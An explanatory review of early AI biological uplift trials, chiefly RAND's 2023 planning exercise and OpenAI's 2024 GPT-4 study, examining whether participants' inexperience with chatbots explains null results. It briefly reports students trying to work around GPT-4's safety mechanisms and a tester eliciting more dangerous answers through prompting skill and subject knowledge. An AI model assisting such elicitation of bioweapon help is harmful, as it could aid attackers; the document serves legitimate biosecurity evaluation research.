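# How participants' unfamiliarity with chatbots shaped early AI biological uplift results

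## What an uplift trial measures and how its users affect the result

An uplift trial measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model improves people's performance at a task compared with using the internet alone. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to an internet arm, which uses only the internet, or an LLM arm, which also uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

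In biology, AI companies and governments use these trials to find out whether a chatbot could help someone with little training do something dangerous, such as making a virus. Participants write plans, answer questions or carry out harmless stand-in tasks in a laboratory. Several early trials, from 2023 to 2025, found little or no uplift, although by the end of that period the models were beating experts on written biology tests. One explanation is that the participants used the chatbots badly. If so, the reassuring results apply only to people who are new to chatbots, and will stop holding as people get used to them. Otherwise, the cause is the models, the tasks, or something about novices that practice with chatbots will not change.

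### Why there is an internet-only arm

Much of what a chatbot tells a novice is also in textbooks, videos and forum posts. So if half the people with a chatbot finish a task, that figure doesn't show how much the chatbot helped unless we also know how many would have finished without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use chatbots may be more technical or motivated than people who don't, and would then do better anyway.

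"Uplift", as the term is used here, can be zero or negative. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, call the term a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses among AI organisations, including one at OpenAI that refers to changes between model versions, not to human performance.

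The internet is a sensible comparison for a lone amateur but a poor one for a state laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift should be defined by an explicit account of the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed gave the comparison group other software or access to human experts, so their uplift figures measure what AI adds relative to those resources rather than to the internet alone.

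Keeping the internet arm free of AI has also become difficult. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and participants can open a chatbot at home. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on both the network and the participants' devices. If such blocking fails, the internet arm gets some of the model's help and the measured uplift shrinks, however well the LLM arm used its chatbots.

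### Why a benchmark score cannot replace the trial

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give directly to a model. It produces a standalone model score, which measures how well the model performs without a human participant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classifies benchmarks as tests of models and controlled studies as tests of what models do for people.

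Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, and for a while they were enough. If a model can't answer a question even when an expert phrases it, a novice is unlikely to get the answer out of it, so a low score was decent evidence of low risk. That argument no longer applies because models now score well. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial that Hong and colleagues report, wrote for the evaluation group METR in February 2026 that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't settle how much risk a model poses. As Hong and colleagues point out, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice would not know to ask them in that form. A written answer also doesn't show that anybody could carry it out in a lab.

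Benchmarks are still easier to repeat than uplift trials, because researchers can rerun them on each new model in an afternoon, while a trial needs new participants every time.

### What users do to the result

Righetti argues in the METR piece that a trial like his own measures both the most the model can do and how well participants use it. Elicitation means getting a model to give the best help it can, through questions, context, files and follow-ups. Specialists do this when a laboratory tests its own model, but in an uplift trial the novices do it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score when working alone and the score of people using it on the same task. In one later trial, the gap was so wide that models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

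Four behaviours could cause such a gap. They are easiest to tell apart in an example unrelated to biology, such as someone asking a chatbot for help with a washing machine that has stopped with water in the drum.

Poor prompting means leaving out information that the model needs and the user could have supplied. For example, a user might type that their washing machine is broken, leave out the make and the error code on the display, and get a general checklist. If the same model gives the right answer once the user adds those details, the prompt was at fault.

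Users can also fail by distrusting correct answers. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell someone that a blocked filter is causing the problem, but they think that sounds too trivial and order a new pump.

An abandoned line of inquiry is an approach that would have worked but that the user drops without evidence that it is wrong. For example, the owner believes the chatbot about the filter, but can't get the cover off on the first try and starts reading about pumps instead.

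Little follow-up questioning means treating the model's first reply as its last, when the reply is unclear or incomplete or has just failed in practice. The chatbot offers five possible causes. The owner tries one, it doesn't help, and the owner never goes back to report the failure or to ask which of the other four fits the error code. (In a chat log this can look just like an abandoned inquiry, since in both cases the conversation simply stops. What separates them is whether the user already had an answer good enough to act on.)

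Researchers have studied low trust under the more exact name of under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. In an uplift trial, under-reliance also includes ignoring a correct answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. An example of over-reliance would be the washing machine owner who replaces a working motor because the chatbot wrongly identified it as the fault.

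Raees and Papangelis also separate trust, an attitude that researchers measure by asking people about it, from reliance, a behaviour they can observe. People sometimes follow advice they don't much trust, so a survey in which participants report doubts about a chatbot does not establish that they rejected correct answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one common measure of reliance, the share of cases in which people change their initial answer to match the AI's advice. To measure under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, researchers need to know the participant's first answer and the correct answer as well as the advice. Participants who work freely for hours or weeks rarely record a first answer, so claims about under-reliance in uplift trials tend to be based on chat logs and questionnaires, which are weaker evidence.

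"Underuse" is an even looser term. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Many said that participants used the models less than the researchers had expected, while some had seen the opposite, with participants forgetting that they could also search the internet. Both remarks concern how much people used the model, not whether they were right to accept what it told them.

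### Three causes that are not the user's doing

A null result, meaning one in which the two arms do not clearly differ, can also come about when users do nothing wrong.

A model may be unable to answer a question correctly however it is phrased. This is easy to mistake for poor prompting, because in both cases the log contains a novice's question followed by a bad reply. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the same model a complete, well-phrased version of the question. Model error may have affected the early trials. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined transcripts from the Active Site trial, which Righetti helped run with 153 laboratory novices. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

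A model may also refuse to answer because of its safety training or filters. Outright refusals are easy to spot in a log, but McCaslin and colleagues mention that safeguards can also lead a model to give a benign but unhelpful reply. Such a reply can be mistaken for ignorance. Refusal rates can also change during a study. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who, while preparing a cybersecurity experiment, saw the same model begin to refuse far more often after an update.

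Some tasks also need tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by watching and doing. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a written recipe conveys this badly. Hong and colleagues give two laboratory examples: keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A lack of tacit knowledge shows when a participant asks a good question, gets a right answer, believes it, persists, and still fails at the bench. How often that happens is in dispute. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on this barrier, because the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. An *in silico* trial, which takes place entirely on a computer, can't settle the question, because only wet-lab work,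 with physical samples, tests participants' tacit knowledge.

### An invented example

How much could users matter? The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the parts combine. Suppose that success at a task turns on one question. The model answers 80% of well-put questions correctly. Users put the question well 60% of the time, accept 70% of the right answers they get, and carry out 75% of the answers they accept. Treat a badly put question as a failure. The share of users who succeed is then

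0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.252,

or about 25%. The model's score on well-put questions was 80%, so the elicitation gap is 55 percentage points, and no single step looks disastrous.

| Invented case | Model right | Question put well | Right answer accepted | Answer carried out | Users who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Better model | 95% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 30% |
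| Better users | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

Replacing the model with a much better one adds five points, while keeping the old model and raising each of the users' steps to 90% adds 33. With the better model and the same users, the elicitation gap also widens to 65 points, because the model's own score rises more than the users' score does.

The comparison depends on the starting numbers, which assume that the users limit success more than the model does. If the model had begun at 30%, the same users would have succeeded about 9% of the time, and the move to a 95% model would have tripled that. Whether real trials are closer to the 80% case or the 30% case is an empirical question, which is why incorrect advice in the transcripts is such important evidence.

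The calculation also leaves out several effects. The steps are not independent, so changing one will probably change the others. A model that explains itself more clearly may persuade more users to accept its answers, and training in prompting may help weaker participants get right answers that they then can't carry out. Users can also search the internet. If everyone who failed with the chatbot had a further 20% chance of succeeding that way, the starting figure of 25% would rise to 40%. Distrust also helps when the model is wrong. In the starting case, one well-put question in five gets a wrong answer, and a user who accepts everything will act on it. Raising acceptance from 70% to 90% has no downside only if users accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones, which novices may be unable to do.

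### Reading the numbers

Published trials report their results in a few statistical terms. To illustrate them, suppose 100 people in each arm attempt the invented task, and 25 succeed in the LLM arm and 20 in the internet arm.

The risk ratio is the proportion who succeed in the LLM arm divided by the proportion who succeed in the internet arm, here 25% over 20%, or 1.25. A value of 1 means no difference. (The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.)

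The odds ratio makes the same comparison using odds, which are successes divided by failures. Here the odds are 25 to 75 against 20 to 80, a ratio of about 1.33. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. In the example with better users, where 58% succeed against 20%, the risk ratio is 2.9 and the odds ratio is 5.5, so anyone who reads an odds ratio as "times more likely to succeed" will overstate the effect.

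A confidence interval is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If a trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. For 25 successes with the model and 20 without it, the interval around the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.74 to 2.1, so the model might have cut success by about a quarter, doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

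Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A hypothetical trial of this size would detect a true difference between 20% and 25% only about 13% of the time, and would need about 1,100 people per arm to reach the usual 80%. With the better users, it would need fewer than 30 per arm. Unskilled use therefore makes a null result more likely in two ways, by shrinking the effect and by making the remaining effect harder to detect. Low power is a practical concern in this field. Hong and colleagues calculated after their trial that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on their main outcome.

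"No significant difference" does not mean "no difference". *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report a result as an estimated change with its interval, and specify the population, task, kind of AI access, comparison and time period. Reported this way, an early null result is a finding about the novices and model tested in a particular year.

### Lasting limits or passing habits

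People who make decisions about AI safety usually also want to know about later years. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few years of getting better at it. The second depends on why the early participants used chatbots as they did, and there are two main hypotheses about that.

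One explanation is that novices use chatbots badly because they know little biology, and that this limit will last. They would not know which details to include in a prompt and could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Hong and colleagues offer this as one possible reading of their results. If it is right, practice with chatbots will help only a little, and success among participants given an LLM will depend much more on knowledge of biology than on experience with AI. The elicitation gap will also stay open as models improve.

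The other possibility is that people behaved this way only while the tool was new to them. Another of the interviewed experts, from an AI company, thought that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning about it. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it can be tested. If it is right, experienced chatbot users should gain more from the model than inexperienced ones in the same trial, and both training and interfaces that prompt users for missing details should narrow the gap. Later volunteers should also outperform earlier ones when both use the same model.

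The same-model condition is hard to meet when comparing a trial from 2023 with one from 2026, because both the models and the users have changed. In the invented example, a better model raised success even though the users had learned nothing. Growth in uplift from one year to the next could therefore come from better models or more skilled users. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give the same model to people with different amounts of practice, or different models to people of similar skill.

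## RAND's 2023 planning exercise with teams of role-players

RAND ran one of the earliest biological uplift trials with chatbots from the summer of 2023 and published it in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant difference between attack plans written by teams with an LLM and those written by teams with only the internet. That result is now out of date, because newer models do raise the risk, as Brent and McKelvey argue in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). But the exercise is still informative about users, because RAND interviewed the teams and read their chat logs.

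### Teams, time and scoring

The participants were 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, who played malicious groups planning a biological attack. They worked in 15 teams of three, which RAND called cells. The main comparison used 12 "red" cells and four scenarios. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random. It didn't name the two models because it didn't want readers to draw conclusions about the risk of any particular product.

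RAND suggested that each red cell include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with LLM experience. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so for most people LLM experience meant a few months of use. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The only guidance on using the models was a two-page introduction. It covered how to converse with the assistant, how it keeps track of context, how to give it standing instructions, how to write prompts and how to deal with refusals.

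Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the finished plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores into a viability score using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This penalises plans with uneven scores. For example, a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3. The experts scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored again.

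### A small difference and a wide margin

Red cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than red cells without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
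| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The estimate is very imprecise because one arm had four cells and the other had eight. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and would have needed ten times the sample to detect one of 0.22.

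The teams also differed in ways unrelated to the models. For example, the internet-only cell in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. That cell got the lowest score in the internet arm, which makes both LLM cells in that scenario look good by comparison. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was in a cell probably mattered much more than whether it had a model.

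RAND's researchers also offer explanations for the null result that are unrelated to how participants used chatbots. The participants may not have known enough to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have kept anyone from producing a realistic plan, and the task may be very hard. No team, with or without a model, produced a plan that scored in the range RAND labelled satisfactory.

In a March article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND had overstated its finding. RAND had announced that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although it had tested only planning. Walsh also pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants, and that numerical scores hide why each plan failed. He made similar criticisms of OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 with experts and students.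 The overstatement objection seems to me only partly right about RAND's full report, which says plainly that its results could not disprove the existence of a risk.

### How the teams used the models

The teams with LLM A mostly complained that it would not answer their questions. One found it "hard to even use as a research assistant" and went back to Google. Another had more success with the internet, and a third said that the model saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature. The fourth got a decent amount of information from it but still checked it on Google. The chat logs show that LLM A did refuse many detailed questions, particularly about biology, and that its users then turned to the internet.

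LLM B answered more freely, but it was slow to use. One team said it sometimes took four or five attempts to get an answer. The model gave its useful material in small pieces. Another team found that the longer they worked with it, the more fact-checking they had to do, and a third thought its inconsistent answers might have left them no better off once they counted the time spent checking.

These accounts don't match the scores. The LLM B team in scenario 1 said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12 red cells. The LLM B team in scenario 4 thought the model might have slowed it down, yet it was the only LLM B team to outscore the internet-only team on the same scenario. Each example is a single team, so this could easily be chance, and the internet-only plan in scenario 4 was weak. Still, participants' satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor guide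 to whether it helped them.

Mouton and colleagues suggest two ways LLM B could have lowered scores. Teams may have over-relied on it by accepting inaccurate answers without checking them, or they may have lost time checking its answers. Both could have happened, in different teams or on different questions. The researchers say they can't determine the cause from their data.

Some teams tried to keep the model involved throughout, but most ended up giving it selected tasks and doing the rest themselves. This could be a sign of inexperience, but a sensible user would also do this with a model that is good at some tasks and bad at others. Mouton and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the planning.

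### The inexperienced cells and the skilled one

Three more teams worked on scenario 3, and at first glance their scores strongly suggest that chatbot skill matters. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of either LLMs or biology. The one using LLM A scored 2.12, the third-lowest of all 15 teams, and the one using LLM B scored 1.25, the lowest. The members of a "black" cell were very experienced with LLMs but had no background in biology or operations. They used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest.

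The crimson cell with LLM B and the black cell had the same model and scenario, and neither knew much biology. Their scores differed by four points, while the average difference between cells with and without a model was 0.22.

But the black cell's skill with chatbots doesn't seem to have produced its score. The central tactics of its plan did not come from the model. After reading the logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues credited its biology score mainly to diligent reading and good interpretation of academic papers. Walsh describes these papers as literature about the models, which would suggest that AI expertise mattered more, but according to RAND they were biology papers.

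The black cell's score of 5.24 is also less reliable than the others. RAND added the cell after seeing the red cells struggle to get useful help, so it started and finished late. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would bring the score to about 4.7, which is still high but below the best red cell's 5.11.

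The black cell was only one team, and three unusually hardworking people could account for its result. Red cells with the same model and the same mix of skills on paper scored from 1.98 to 3.37 across the four scenarios, and those with LLM A scored from 2.37 to 5.11. People who have become very good at using chatbots may also tend to be good at research, and would then score high even without a model. RAND had no comparable internet-only team to check this.

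The crimson cells' low scores are also hard to interpret, because they could come from not knowing biology, not knowing how to use the models, or both. The exercise had no internet-only crimson cell, so nobody can tell whether the models helped the crimson cells, hurt them or made no difference.

If anything, the black cell counts slightly against the idea that unfamiliarity caused the null result. Its members knew how to get answers out of a chatbot but still found the literature more useful, as one would expect if that summer's models offered little help. However, a single team is weak evidence for this too.

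### Habit, refusal or a weak model

Refusal is the best-supported cause of poor use. The teams with LLM A reported refusals, which also appear in the logs, so they returned to Google largely because of the model's responses rather than habit. The teams with LLM B tried repeatedly, at least partly because its safeguards slowed them down. If unfamiliarity were the explanation, we would expect them to have asked few follow-up questions instead.

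Some of the trouble came from weak models. Teams described LLM B's answers as inconsistent, so the answers needed checking. Checking is a user habit, but it is not in itself under-reliance. RAND did not report how many of the models' answers were correct or how many correct answers the teams discarded, so the exercise can't show whether the teams trusted the models too little or too much.

Poor prompting is harder to rule out. Mouton and colleagues found no output in the logs that gave the LLM teams a meaningful advantage over the internet-only teams, and took this as evidence that the models could not help with the task. But the logs contain answers only to the questions participants asked, and RAND did not report testing the same models with better versions of those questions. It also did not report how the models scored on their own, so the elicitation gap cannot be calculated.

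A model may refuse one wording of a question and answer another, so some apparent refusals may also reflect the user's prompting skill. When LLM A refused a question, researchers cannot tell from the log whether it would otherwise have answered correctly.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), an outside review, also noted that RAND did not name the models and that no team used a model without also having the internet, so it is unclear how well people would have done with the model alone. Leaving the models unnamed also makes it harder to study the role of user skill, because other researchers can't try better prompts on the same models.

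The 12 red cells could not have shown the effect of experience with chatbots, because RAND's suggested team composition put someone with LLM experience in every cell. This does help make the arms comparable. Ella Guest, who co-wrote RAND's report, later worked on the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, in which experts recommended measuring participants' skill with AI during recruitment, randomising separately within each level of experience, and accounting for skill in the analysis.

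A much larger planning trial has since adopted part of that advice. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 participants write plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear areas. The researchers tried to spread prior LLM experience evenly across the groups. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. The researchers found no material uplift in biology from an unreleased Amazon frontier model.

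To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. A smaller benefit could have gone uncounted. The trial makes it harder to attribute RAND's null result entirely to old models or a tiny sample. But it does not show whether experienced users gain more from a model, because spreading experience evenly between groups only stops it from distorting the comparison.

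## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 with experts and students

About a week after RAND's report, OpenAI published a trial that examined the effect of chatbot experience, which RAND's red cells could not show. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes 100 people working on written biology tasks, half of them with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but OpenAI did not consider the difference conclusive.

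The result reflects the AI available at the time. The standard model in the trial was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which participants used without web browsing or data analysis tools. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* placed even a quick-response model in the company's "High" capability category for biology and chemistry. The 2024 trial is still useful for what it recorded about its participants.

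### The tasks and the training

Fifty of the participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience. The other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Everyone worked alone, under live supervision, for up to five hours.

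The five tasks covered the stages of creating a biological threat, starting with the choice of an approach and ending with release. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had supplied some of RAND's role-players, based each task on a different agent and process so that the answers would not together form a usable plan. A Gryphon expert graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a model then checked them.

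The main measure was accuracy, scored from 1 to 10 based on whether an answer included all the key steps. Walsh pointed out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, and could score about the same as someone who found nothing. This makes the scale sensitive to user behaviour, because a participant could lose several points by not asking one follow-up question.

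OpenAI trained its participants more thoroughly than RAND had. The training session taught them to prompt the model to work step by step, give evidence for its conclusions and indicate when it had no answer. It also covered refusals and hallucinations (confident but false statements). Participants had time to practise with the models and could ask Gryphon or OpenAI staff questions.

The internet-only groups also received this training. This was sensible because training only the LLM groups might also have taught them some biology, a risk that McCaslin and colleagues describe. Most of the practitioners they interviewed thought that a trial meant to find the most a model can do should use people who are trained in AI tools or already familiar with them.

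Everyone in the LLM arm had a training session, so complete unfamiliarity with chatbots is unlikely to explain the small gains. But one session provides much less experience than months of practice, and OpenAI had no untrained group with which to measure the training's effect. The company also didn't report how the model scored on the five tasks by itself, so nobody can calculate the elicitation gap. It had chosen human participants partly because it expected them to get more out of the model than a fixed set of questions would, by adjusting prompts, correcting mistakes and following up.

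### A small gain and a disputed correction

Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, which measured how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect how much people wrote down, because models produce long answers and people using search engines don't record everything they find. Access to the model made no clear difference to how original the answers were, how long participants took or how hard they found the tasks.

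None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple tests. A researcher who runs many tests will probably get a few "significant" results by luck. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 0.05 threshold is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and cohort, so accuracy alone took ten tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.005.

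The corrected threshold of 0.005 is severe for groups of only 25 people. At the usual threshold, a one-sided test on two groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is already large. At 0.005, the difference has to be about one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test on total accuracy, without the correction, would have been significant.

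The psychologist Gary Marcus soon objected that this single test was the right one. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers searching through many possible effects, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He also noted that among experts, the share scoring at least 8 out of 10 was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 tries if each task were a coin toss.

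I think Marcus is right about the main test, but the coin comparison is too generous. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on every task. He also highlights one task on which four of the 25 experts with the model reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. But if five of the 50 experts would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

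OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance in this study. Standard tests mainly guard against false positives, but in a trial meant to give early warning of danger, missing a real effect could do much more harm. The most reasonable reading is that GPT-4 probably helped a little, at least among experts. The remaining question is why the gain was so small, particularly for students, which leaves less for poor chatbot use to explain than if GPT-4 had made no difference.

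### Why familiarity and gains ran in opposite directions

About half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. Yet the students' average gain was less than a third of the experts', which suggests that familiarity with chatbots was not the main factor.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of language models | Very few | About half |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
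| Gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Conversations flagged for a refusal or error | 3 (about 1%) | 30 (about 10%) |
| Median time to finish | 3.03 hours | 3.16 hours |

The comparison between experts and students is confounded because the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, partly to compensate for their inexperience with chatbots. For security, it limited that version to this vetted group, who used it in a monitored facility. Students used the public version, and OpenAI observed them spending a non-trivial amount of time trying to work around its safety mechanisms. A forum summary from the time, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, concluded that the study probably underestimated how much GPT-4 could help students.

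Refusals may have limited how much GPT-4 helped participants. OpenAI counted refusals in two ways, and both counts include some technical errors. A search for typical refusal wording flagged 30 student conversations and three expert ones. A GPT-4 classifier found a much smaller gap between the groups, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses.

If a response here means one answered task, as it does elsewhere in the study, the 25 students with GPT-4 gave about 125 responses. For refusals to explain the whole 0.63-point difference between the cohorts' gains, each of the 28 affected responses would have to have lost about 2.8 points. That is possible on a scale where one early mistake loses the credit for later work. But if the students had as many technical errors as the experts, only 11 of the 28 were refusals, and each would have to have lost about seven points, which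 is hard to believe.

A student who got one refusal may have stopped asking that kind of question, which would lower scores without adding to the refusal count. The research version also gave fuller answers than the standard model. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard model listed 10. It was also more likely to cite sources, though it invented some of them. The experts may therefore have gained more partly because their model gave fuller answers, even to questions that neither version refused.

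The experts also knew more biology. OpenAI read a sample of ten responses from each cohort, with the accompanying conversations, and found that experts asked more detailed questions. This fits the lasting-limit explanation. A commenter on a forum post titled *GPT-4o System Card*, about a later OpenAI model, described something similar from testing models for biological risk. The commenter got the most dangerous answers when using both prompting skill and full knowledge of the subject, and less dangerous ones when pretending to know little. Both observations are informal, and neither separates the effect of knowledge from that of prompting skill.

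The difference between the cohorts could also be partly due to chance. The difference between two uncertain gains is more uncertain than either gain, by a factor of about 1.4 if scores vary equally in all four groups. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

Comparing participants within one cohort avoids the problem of the two models, and OpenAI looked for a link between prior use and accuracy. It found none, but warned that the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. If daily users were split evenly between the students with and without GPT-4, about 12 of the students with GPT-4 used chatbots every day and about 13 did not. A comparison that small would usually miss any difference below about one standard deviation. The experts included hardly any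 daily users to compare.

Frequency of use is also a crude measure of skill, since someone can use a chatbot every day to tidy up emails without learning to question it about a technical problem. Training may have narrowed any difference between frequent and infrequent users. OpenAI reported only on the link between frequency of use and average accuracy, not on whether GPT-4 raised experienced users' scores more than inexperienced users' scores. Hong and colleagues later tested in the laboratory whether prior experience affected how much people benefited from LLMs, and found no clear effect.

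OpenAI removed the confound in a follow-up reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024. It randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse. OpenAI published the pass rates only as a chart and rated the model's biological risk as low. The forum post on the card said the same chart showed a clear boost from the model, and called it puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts. Both readings can be right, because a model can help people noticeably and still fall short of a company's threshold for concern. Similar scores would count against the idea that novices know too little biology to use a model well, at least on written tasks like these. But the card didn't report participants' chatbot experience, so the follow-up can't show whether familiarity with chatbots affected the results.

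### Messages, websites and two unused hours

People with GPT-4 visited fewer web pages per question, so the model replaced some of their searching. Students appeared to send it more messages than experts did. Students were the more practised users and may have asked more follow-up questions, but they may also have made repeated attempts to get past refusals. An expert who puts all the relevant detail into one question also needs fewer messages.

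Few people ran out of time. Half the participants in each cohort finished within about three of the five hours allowed, and only two of the 100 failed to finish. Most answers could still have been better, since very few people scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks. Participants therefore stopped with time left and steps missing from their answers, as would be expected if they asked few follow-up questions.

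People also stop early when they think they have finished. The median times cover everyone in a cohort, including those with only the internet, and OpenAI found no evidence that access to GPT-4 changed how long people took, so whatever made participants stop early was not peculiar to chatbot users. Pay may have contributed. Walsh reports that the experts earned $100 an hour, and an hourly rate gives no particular reason to improve an answer that already seems good enough. The practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues recommended adding bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers may be highly motivated and persistent.

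Unused time also can't show that more questions would have helped, because GPT-4 might have repeated itself or added errors that a student could not detect. OpenAI reported no test of this, but researchers could run one by continuing the unfinished conversations with the same model, asking the obvious next questions and grading the revised answers. If scores rose, the participants had stopped too soon; if not, the model had little useful information left to add.

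### Whether optional use is realistic

Participants in the LLM arm did not have to use GPT-4. Their instructions were to use whatever they found most helpful, including search engines and their own knowledge. OpenAI says that a "small but significant fraction" either never used GPT-4 or relied on it without submitting any websites, but doesn't report separately how many never used it.

Participants who don't use the model lower the average gain. If five of the 25 experts ignored GPT-4 and gained nothing, the experts' average gain of 0.88 would mean a gain of 1.1 among the 20 who used it. That is a modest difference, and non-use can't plausibly explain the students' average gain of 0.25. About 18 of the 25 students would have had to ignore GPT-4 for those who used it to have gained 0.88, which doesn't fit with students sending it more messages than the experts did.

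OpenAI acknowledged that letting participants choose whether to use the model might understate what it could do, but argued that this was realistic because a hostile actor might also wrongly dismiss chatbots. Optional use is a reasonable way to estimate what happens when a model becomes available. If some people would ignore the model and get no help from it, a trial that forced everyone to use it would overstate its average effect.

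The argument is weaker as a defence of this study. OpenAI wanted a test that would warn of danger early, and it tried to elicit the full range of the model's capabilities by training participants and giving experts a version that didn't refuse. A participant who never opens the chatbot provides no evidence about those capabilities. Averages can also mislead about misuse, because the concern is the few people who succeed. A determined attacker with months to spare has more reason to try every available tool than a volunteer with an afternoon's work.

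Realistic trial conditions also change over time. Some people in 2023 ignored chatbots because they were new or had a reputation for making things up. If more people now turn to a chatbot first, a trial that reproduced the habits of 2023 would understate the present risk, even with the same model.

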